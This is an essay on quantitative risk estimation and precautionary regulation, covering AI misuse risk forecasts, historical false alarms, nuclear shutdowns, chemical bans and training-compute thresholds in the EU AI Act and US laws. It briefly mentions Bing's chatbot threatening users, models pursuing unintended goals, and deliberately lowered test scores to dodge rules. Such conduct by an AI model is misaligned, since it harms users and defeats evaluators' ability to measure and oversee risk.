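SaferAI, a French nonprofit organisation, tried to estimate the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine models of different kinds of attack and divided each attack into steps. Experts estimated how much an AI system with a given score on tests of hacking skill would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. SaferAI also asked language models to play the role of experts. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges of estimates and multiplied them to obtain a range of results.

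Suppose, for illustration, that experts agree that AI multiplies each of these four quantities by somewhere between 1 and 3. The total harm could then be anywhere from unchanged to 81 times as large. If a computer draws the four numbers independently and evenly on a logarithmic scale, nine out of ten draws multiply the total harm by between about 3 and 26. This narrower range assumes that the four numbers are independent. If the experts overestimate AI in general, they will probably overestimate all four, and the true multiplier may be close to 1.

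The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about biological risks for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a particular test, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but when researchers ran the test, an existing model had already reached it.

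The 0.3% and 1.5% figures are hard to check, but the date in the forecast could be checked, and the experts got it badly wrong. Their estimate of the added danger could still be right, since knowing how epidemics start is a different skill from predicting AI progress. But the higher figure became relevant years earlier than they expected.

Specialists and good general forecasters disagree even more about the worst outcomes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They exchanged arguments for months and then gave these median probabilities.

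| Outcome by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The difference matters for policy. If both groups' median probabilities of extinction applied to the next ten years, Jones's cost-benefit model would justify spending more than 23% of national output using the specialists' median, but almost nothing using the superforecasters'.

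The institute later scored the questions that could be answered by 2025 and found the groups about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the people who did well on these short-term questions were not consistently more or less worried about catastrophe, so the scores do not show which group's forecasts for 2100 are more reliable.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) note in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission has not issued a specific method for calculating it. They warn that if companies choose the method, they may engage in "risk hacking" by selecting one that puts their product in a less regulated class. In ASSURANCE, experienced teams with no stake in the outcome produced estimates thousands of times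 apart, so a company might be able to get a low estimate without doing anything dishonest.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, accept that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe may span a very broad range and give no clear line. They advise regulators to add a safety margin to any limit on risk. For example, if society will tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of some disaster and estimates may be 100 times too low, a developer would have to show an estimate no higher than one in a million. This is sensible when regulators know how large the error could be, but if it could be any size, no estimate would be low enough and the limit would act as a ban.

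### When a wide range is enough

A regulator does not need a precise estimate if every value in the range of estimates leads to the same decision. The ASSURANCE organisers invented a dense population around their plant, and the teams estimated how many people would be affected by an accident of a size expected once in 100,000 years. The answers ranged from 20 to 2,000, a factor of 100, but all of them exceeded the Dutch limit of 10, so the teams agreed that the plant was too dangerous for that location.

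Estimates can also rank dangers whose sizes are uncertain, which Rae and colleagues cite as one of the main defences of risk assessment. All six ASSURANCE teams that calculated frequencies ended up ranking the ships' loading arm as the most likely part to break, even though their figures for it ranged from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years, so the plant's manager could sensibly inspect it first. The teams also agreed at first that the lorry's tank was the least likely to rupture, but in the recalculated figures two teams put the refrigerated tank lower.

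The ranking is most reliable when the same uncertainty affects all the options. Suppose a leak would cause €10 billion of damage, and its probability is somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in a million a year. One valve would halve the probability and another would cut it by 90%, and each costs €1 million a year. The second valve is better whatever the probability is. But whether to buy it depends on the number that nobody knows:

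| Chance of a leak per year | Expected loss per year | Saved by the better valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 million | €9 million |
| 1 in 9,000 | €1.1 million | €1 million |
| 1 in a million | €10,000 | €9,000 |

The valve is worth buying only if the probability of a leak is greater than about 1 in 9,000. A regulator choosing between two technologies has a harder problem, because the estimate for a gene drive may be far too low while the estimate for a chemical plant is far too high. The regulator could then misjudge which technology is more likely to cause harm, as well as how likely each is to do so.

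The table also shows what to measure next. More research is worthwhile if it could reveal whether the true probability is above or below one in 9,000, and if it costs less than the mistake it might prevent. In the ASSURANCE project, measuring the pipes and checking how many hours they were in use would have settled most of the argument about them. Experiments could measure how much spilled ammonia evaporates from water. No comparable experiment can show how often AI would cause human extinction, although researchers can study some of the steps that might lead to it.

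### How to test the estimates

The simplest test is to repeat exercises like ASSURANCE with better data and common definitions, and see whether independent teams' estimates come within, say, a factor of ten of one another. In *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), Terje Aven judged that risk assessments do not in general meet the standards of reliability (giving consistent results) and validity (measuring what they are supposed to), but that they can under certain conditions.

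Consistent estimates can still be inaccurate, so analysts also need to compare predictions with events. Rae and colleagues found only a few studies that do this, including ones by the American nuclear regulator and NASA. The studies covered fairly frequent failures, typically of individual parts of a system. Such comparisons can show whether the inputs are good, but they leave out accidents in which several parts fail together or someone does something the analysts did not think of.

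Regulators could also test the final probability estimates for chemical plants by pooling them. Suppose the safety reports of 5,000 Seveso sites put the average chance of a certain kind of major accident at one in 5,000 a year. Together, those sites should have about one such accident a year. If they have ten a year, the reports understate the average chance by a factor of about ten, and a few years of records would show this. The comparison would not reveal which reports were wrong, but regulators could use it to correct the average.

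A self-sustaining gene drive cannot be tested in this way, because the first release might be the only one. For AI, analysts could test a model of catastrophic harm by publishing its predictions about smaller harms that it should also cover, such as the number of successful cyberattacks next year or the losses from them. If these predictions are wrong by a factor of 100, regulators have little reason to rely on the model's estimate for a catastrophe. Accurate predictions would let regulators use the model with more confidence for similar attacks on a somewhat larger scale, but it would still be untested for an event unlike any in the record.

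## What the mistakes of each approach have cost

People can judge approaches to regulation, like risk estimates, by comparing them with what happened. They count false positives, where regulators restricted a safe product, and false negatives, where regulators allowed a harmful one. False positives are harder to count because a product that regulators keep off the market has no users, so researchers may never collect the data that would show it is safe. Harmful products that stay on sale eventually have victims.

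### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*, about hazards that governments were slow to act on. All the cases in the first volume (2001), such as asbestos, were false negatives. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of false positives but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for some.

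They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false positive. Most came from a few works, several of them by well-known critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
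| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In an article for Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, objected that this definition leaves out any scare that did not lead to regulation. It also wrongly accused the review of treating the MMR vaccine as an open question. Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link with autism, and they exclude the case because no government restricted the vaccine. But some British parents refused it, so a false alarm can do harm even when regulators never act on it.

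A more serious weakness is that the definition requires too much evidence of safety. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If scientists so rarely declare anything harmless, few restrictions can ever qualify as mistakes. There would be 20 false positives instead of four if half of the 32 unsettled cases were harmless and regulators had restricted them.

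Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their evidence cannot establish this, because neither group of cases was a random sample of regulators' decisions. The first volume consisted of false negatives, and the 88 cases were included because someone had complained about them. The review does show that many well-known complaints about over-regulation were mistaken, since 28 of them concerned real dangers.

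Two of the four genuine false positives involved no restrictions. One was in 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease to destroy much of the harvest. The other was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which began after a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population.

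No epidemic came. Health officials had vaccinated about 40 million people when they stopped in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people. The campaign cost roughly $225 million, including compensation and legal costs.

This was a mistake in hindsight, but it may have been a good decision at the time. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the country and cost it $3.9 billion. Congress voted $135 million for the vaccine. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a 3.5% chance of an epidemic was enough to justify the money, even without counting the lives. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials thought this would leave too little time to distribute the vaccine, but waiting would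 have avoided the deaths it caused.

### The nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

Economists can measure the cost of a precaution more directly by estimating what would have happened without it. Two teams did this for the nuclear shutdowns after the March 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station. Germany decided to close its reactors permanently. This resembles a cut-off, because the tsunami in Japan was little evidence of how likely an accident was in Germany. Japan's reactors stopped one after another, but its policy was closer to a rebuttable presumption, because owners could restart their reactors once they met new safety standards.

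In Japan, utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions and much less in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much less electricity people used and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They found at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total was about 4,600.

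They compared their figure with 1,232 deaths from the accident. The evacuation caused those deaths, not radiation, so they were partly the result of another precaution. Closing the reactors also didn't have to lead to deaths from cold, since the government could have subsidised heating. But a regulator has to consider what people will actually do after a shutdown, and in Japan many turned down the heating.

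Nuclear power once supplied a quarter of Germany's electricity. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power plants to model which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* explains that wind, solar and hydroelectric power grew by more than the lost nuclear power. If the reactors had kept running, that growth would have replaced fossil fuels instead, and Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity. The economists estimated that the extra air pollution killed 1,100 people a year.

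According to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, a 2019 working paper put the total cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for air pollution. The version published in a journal in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion. It concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile.

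Experts working with the United Nations projected in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. To match 1,100 deaths a year, Germany's closed reactors would have had to cause an accident of that size about every four years. Some estimates for Chernobyl are several times higher, but even an accident that killed 100,000 people would have to happen about once every 90 years. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, so analysts can put a reasonable cap on the loss, and almost any such cap favours keeping Germany's reactors open.

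Mark Delucchi, an energy researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that everyone already knew coal was probably worse than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. That is a fair point about new reactors, but Germany was closing existing ones while it still burned coal. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases without the shutdowns. Jarvis and his co-authors' estimate of 1,100 deaths a year would pass that total in less than six years, so the two models don't agree closely, although both give thousands of deaths.

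Deaths from air pollution are easy to overlook because no one can tell which individual deaths it caused. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, warns that attention to reactors after Fukushima may have distracted people from coal, the leading source of fine particles. The study cites a World Health Organization estimate that air pollution kills 7 million people a year worldwide.

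American utilities were already cutting back on new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so critics of precaution have a weaker case when they also blame it for the end of American reactor building after the accident. Hansen and Tickner point out that utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by September 1974 and ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so many of the planned reactors would probably have gone unbuilt anyway.

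### Replacing one hazard with another

Coal was already legal in Germany, so nobody had to show that it was safer than the reactors it replaced. A similar problem occurs with chemicals when companies replace a restricted substance with one that later turns out to be harmful too, which regulators call "regrettable substitution". *The implementation of the substitution principle in European chemical legislation* (Slunge, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) lists documented cases among solvents, phthalates (which make plastic soft), flame retardants and the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Many makers of plastics and till receipts also replaced BPA with closely related chemicals that have similar effects on hormones.

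Companies have good reason to replace a restricted chemical with a close relative, which will probably work in the same way and need few changes to the product. But it may also do harm in the same way. Neonicotinoids, once the world's most common insecticides, block a receptor in insects' nerves, and the EU has stopped approving most of them for use on crops because they harm bees. Manufacturers developed two replacements, sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone, that act on the same receptor. A later review found that both also harm beneficial insects at realistic doses. In 2022 the EU restricted sulfoxaflor to permanent greenhouses, while its food safety authority saw no reason to reconsider flupyradifurone.

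Regrettable substitution can happen under either approach, since a company will look for the same kind of replacement whether a regulator bans a chemical for its hazard or after a full risk assessment. The cause is regulating one substance at a time. Some substitutions work well. In the 1970s, American regulators worried that nitrites in bacon could form carcinogens. They did not ban nitrites, because nitrites prevent botulism, but they made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound to block the reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year of the start of a monitoring programme, nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of these carcinogens.

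European law requires regulators to look for safer alternatives to pesticides with certain hazardous properties, but none of the 278 assessments cited by Slunge and colleagues found one that could replace the product. The assessment rules make finding one unlikely. To stop pests from becoming resistant, assessors usually want three or four different kinds of pesticide to remain available for each use, and they consider a non-chemical method only if at least three chemical ones exist. A separate study of neonicotinoids that did not apply those rules found a non-chemical alternative for 78% of uses.

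### Did the pesticide cut-offs empty the shelves?

Before the EU adopted its cut-offs for pesticides in 2009, the chemical industry predicted that they would eliminate 85% of active substances, and the British government's pesticide agency supported that prediction, according to *Pesticides* by the campaign group PAN Europe. The European Commission and Sweden expected a loss of at most 5%, and Sweden listed 23 substances that it thought would go.

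The forecast of an 85% loss was badly wrong. Slunge and colleagues found that the EU had 454 approved active substances in December 2022, slightly fewer than in 2017 but more than in 2008. For those 454 to be the remaining 15%, the EU would have had to start with about 3,000, roughly three times as many as it had even in the early 1990s.

The accuracy of the 5% forecast is harder to establish. Sweden's 23 substances would be about 5% of the 2022 list, but new approvals can hide losses. Companies also often let an approval expire instead of applying to renew it, possibly because they expected to fail a cut-off or had a better product to sell. Part of the original gap between the forecasts may also exist because each side was assessing different cut-offs, as the European Parliament had proposed stricter ones than the final law contained. The long delay in defining hormone disruptors will have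 postponed some losses too.

An earlier reform removed far more pesticides without using these cut-offs. In 1993, Europe began to review all of its roughly 1,000 active substances. By 2009, according to the European Commission, about 67% had left the market because companies did not submit a complete dossier or withdrew it, and about 7% had failed the assessment. Requiring companies to pay for the evidence therefore removed many more substances than the regulators' assessments did. Some of the 67% were probably safe products that sold too little to cover the cost of testing, but nobody has counted those as false positives.

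### Waiting for proof: asbestos in the United States

American law on industrial chemicals used to put the burden of proof on the regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed about 62,000 chemicals already in use to stay on the market without testing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but it had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately.

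In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years, depending on how it discounted future deaths, and would cost $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5 million per life.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is dangerous but held that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not shown that milder measures, such as warning labels, would fail. They also examined products one by one and found that banning asbestos pipes would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

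The court's objection about the pipes was reasonable, since the same money could probably have saved more people elsewhere. The harm from the ruling came afterward, when the EPA did not complete another restriction on an existing chemical under this part of the law until 2019. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted only five existing chemicals or chemical groups that the EPA had ever restricted under the act. These included asbestos and also PCBs, which Congress had told the agency to ban.

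By the EPA's estimate, the loss of the asbestos ban led to at most about 200 deaths, because industry had already given up most uses. Chemicals that the EPA did not try to restrict may have done more harm. One was methylene chloride, a paint stripper whose fumes can kill within hours. Hoang and colleagues (2021) counted 85 such deaths in the United States between 1980 and 2018. The EPA banned its sale to consumers as a paint stripper in 2019.

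Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA must now ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. It still considers cost when choosing a restriction, but it no longer has to prove that its choice is the least burdensome. It must also review existing chemicals on a schedule. In March 2024, 33 years after the court's ruling, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it.

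Calculating risk does not require the very high standards of proof that the Scholars Strategy Network describes as a growing feature of American regulation. The EPA could have estimated risks under a law that made companies supply the data, as it does for pesticides. But moving the burden of proof to companies does not guarantee quick decisions. The EU made that change for industrial chemicals in 2006, yet Slunge and colleagues report that authorities have not reached a final conclusion on about 90% of registered substances, often because companies left basic hazard data out of their registrations.

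### Comparing Europe and America at random

Researchers could compare Europe with the United States to see which approach works better if Europe were consistently more cautious. Most comparisons rely on cases such as beef hormones or genetically modified crops, which are famous because the two sides disagreed about them. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues instead drew their cases at random in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005).

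They first gathered 403 published lists of risks, containing 11,992 entries. They removed duplicates, risks from other parts of the world and a few entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. This left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they then scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly.

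On average they found no significant difference between Europe and America. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change. The Regulatory Review describes a stronger shift, with America having the stricter rules on matters such as car emissions and new drugs until 1990 and Europe having them afterwards. Both accounts could be right if the shift was concentrated in prominent cases. In *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) summarise a later book that Wiener and Hammitt helped to edit, which concludes that each side is cautious about different risks.

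These scores show which side was stricter but not which was right, so they do not count false positives or false negatives. They also weight all risks equally, whether police work or nuclear power. Each risk had only a 3.5% chance of being in the sample, so if one technology on the list could kill millions of people, the study probably left it out. Including it would hardly have changed the average.

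### Why a catastrophe may be missing from the record

When a few rare events account for most of the possible harm, the record of past mistakes will probably understate the benefit of precaution. Suppose a precaution causes 1,000 deaths a year and prevents a disaster that would otherwise kill 10 million people about once in 1,000 years. On average it prevents 10,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as it causes. But without the precaution, there is still a 95% chance that no such disaster would happen in any given 50 years. A comparison of 50 years with the precaution and 50 years without it would therefore probably show 50,000 deaths from the precaution and no benefit.

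When no disaster follows a precaution, the record does not show whether the precaution prevented one. A regulator cannot settle that question from past false alarms or past false negatives. Asbestos showed that officials can ignore good evidence for decades, but its victims fell ill over many years and governments could still stop using it, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. The German study shows that a shutdown can cause deaths, but it does not show how many deaths the release of a self-sustaining gene drive might cause.

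Records of limited harms are more informative about how companies and governments behave, because that behaviour depends little on how bad the worst outcome is. The EPA took ten years to prepare its asbestos ban and then lost it in court. A similar delay would matter much more for something that spreads or builds up than it did for asbestos pipes.

The substitution cases suggest that regulators should ask what people will use instead of a technology before banning it. Germany's replacement of reactors with coal removed a small chance of a large accident but caused a steady loss of life. This was a bad trade because the harm from a reactor accident is limited. If the technology could have caused unlimited harm, 1,100 deaths a year might have been worth accepting, provided the replacement could not also cause a catastrophe.

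Companies also adapt to the exact wording of a regulatory trigger. When a ban names one molecule, they switch to a closely related one, so legislators may do better to name the dangerous property or, as in the proposed PFAS restriction, the whole chemical family. Testing rules create a similar problem. Under the EU's law on industrial chemicals, authorities systematically check a substance for persistence and toxicity only when a company makes or imports at least 10 tonnes of it a year, and they cannot classify it as hazardous if the data are missing. A company that suspects its substance is hazardous therefore has a reason not to test it, unless the law treats a missing test as a failed one.

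## Training compute as the trigger in AI rules

Legislators in Europe and the United States have made training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model, a trigger for safety duties. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A company can put off testing a model for dangerous abilities, but it always knows roughly how much compute it used to train the model because it had to pay for the chips and electricity.

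### Counting the operations

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, while it processes a huge amount of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. A developer can therefore estimate the total before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

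Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public list of large models, gives the same figure.

Another way to estimate the total is to count chips. Heim and Koessler calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 1,000 for a year. They estimated that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

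### The presumption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it was trained with less compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The criteria include the number of users, and the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

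According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold. In the notification, the company may argue that the model will be less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end as soon as it informs the company. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold. The company must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

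This is a rebuttable presumption, but milder than the one for medicines, because an AI company that fails to rebut it may still sell its model if it does the safety work. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

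The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models, which makes it an odd measure of hazard. Suppose a leading model can help an amateur shut down a power grid. A year later, another company releases a model with the same abilities, but its rivals' models are now much more capable. The company can argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced, although it could do just as much damage to the grid. A relative test is a sensible way for a small agency to choose which models to examine first, and it may also track danger if defences improve as fast as the models do. If defences do not keep up, dangerous models will fall outside the definition.

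### Has the Commission used its powers?

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms become more efficient. It can do this by delegated act, without a new law from the European Parliament. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission's research centre also published an outside study of compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

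The European Commission had still not committed to changing the training-compute threshold by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

The Commission must also publish and update a list of models in the systemic-risk class, according to the provision as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A company whose model has been designated can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement for August, describes the duties for systemic-risk models but does not name any designated model.

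### The American laws

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced the other common threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. It required companies to tell the government about any model they were training above that threshold, including how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first publicly known model above the general threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month.

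In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), Newsom asked whether the law should depend on computation and cost or on a system's "actual risks". He then commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

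California's SB 53, which became law later that year, defines a "frontier model" using a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own methods of managing risk, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods, and gives officials the means to check.

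Other American lawmakers have copied California. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that criticises fixed thresholds, compares the laws in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered smaller models derived from large ones, but amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Status | Kind of trigger |
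|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Rebuttable presumption |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Screening trigger |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Screening trigger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Enacted | Screening trigger |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Discussion draft in the US House | Same definition as California |
| 2023 executive order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Revoked | Screening trigger |

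Under California's law, the developer assesses its own model and does not need an agency's approval to release it. A developer cannot get an exemption by showing that its model is harmless. This would be unfair if the compute threshold were a cut-off for release, but the developer of a harmless model only has to explain publicly how it manages risk.

### Why regulators use compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute as a trigger. Researchers have repeatedly found that models trained with more computation make fewer errors in predicting text, in patterns called scaling laws. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at other tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. More people are also likely to rely on it and be affected when it fails.

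Training compute is easy to measure, and the companies that rent out chips can confirm the amount without seeing how the model works. A developer that uses less compute to avoid regulation will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it might deliberately lower a model's score on one test and lose very little.

The best reason for using compute is that regulators can know it before the model exists. Developers can test a model's abilities only after at least partly training it, and can count its users only after release. The probability of a catastrophe may be uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more even after careful study, as the estimates of accidents and pandemics showed. If lawmakers want to require some companies to have good security before training starts, they have to identify those companies by a quantity the companies already know by then.

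Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it is linked to risk only through two other quantities, each imperfectly. Compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts its capabilities, which predict the risk. Suppose each of these three correlations is 0.8, which is strong, and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between compute and risk is then

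0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

and compute explains only about a quarter of the differences in risk between models (0.51² ≈ 0.26). This is enough to decide which models to look at first, but far too little to decide which ones to ban. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter", and that tests of what a model can do should determine the safeguards.

Another argument for these laws is that regulators cannot get better evidence without them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds to politicians, including Newsom, who wanted evidence of harm before regulating. It points out that companies hold much of this evidence and publish it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. A duty to disclose can be reasonable even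 if the evidence of danger is weak, because one of its purposes is to find out whether the danger is real.

### How many models are above the lines?

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10²⁶ figure arbitrary, and the Center for Data Innovation says there is no strong technical basis for any of the definitions. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The thresholds make more sense as ways to identify the leading models of the time. GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the European threshold of 10²⁵ covered the most advanced models already on sale, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ covered only later ones.

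Heim and Koessler estimated that the leading models of 2024 were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and found that training compute had been growing about fourfold each year. If that growth continued for two years, the range for 2026 would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

A July 2024 count identified four models above the EU's training-compute threshold, only one of which had an officially reported compute figure. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 at the end of that year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 and listed another 22 that might be above the threshold. Some of the increase probably comes from more thorough searching.

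These counts are uncertain because most companies do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from a model's test scores, and when it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could easily be above or below the threshold. The developer knows the true figure, so this is a problem for outsiders who want to check whether a company should have notified the Commission.

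Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives three forecasts of the number of notable models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more companies | About 80 | 528 |

Even the lowest forecast for 2030 is far more than the handful of models the threshold originally covered. The true number could be higher, because the forecast leaves out obscure models and counts all versions built on one training run as a single model.

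A regulator has to read what all these companies submit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had found a year earlier. A fixed compute threshold may therefore become less useful as more models cross it, even if each company's duties are light, because the regulator has less time for the models most likely to be dangerous.

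### What happens as training becomes more efficient

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability halves every year. What took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 then takes

10²⁵ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴

in 2026. Chips also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. The table combines the two trends, using their estimate of $7 million as the starting cost.

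| Year | Compute needed for the same capability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10²⁵ FLOP | $7 million |
| 2024 | 5 × 10²⁴ | $2.5 million |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | $900,000 |
| 2026 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | $330,000 |

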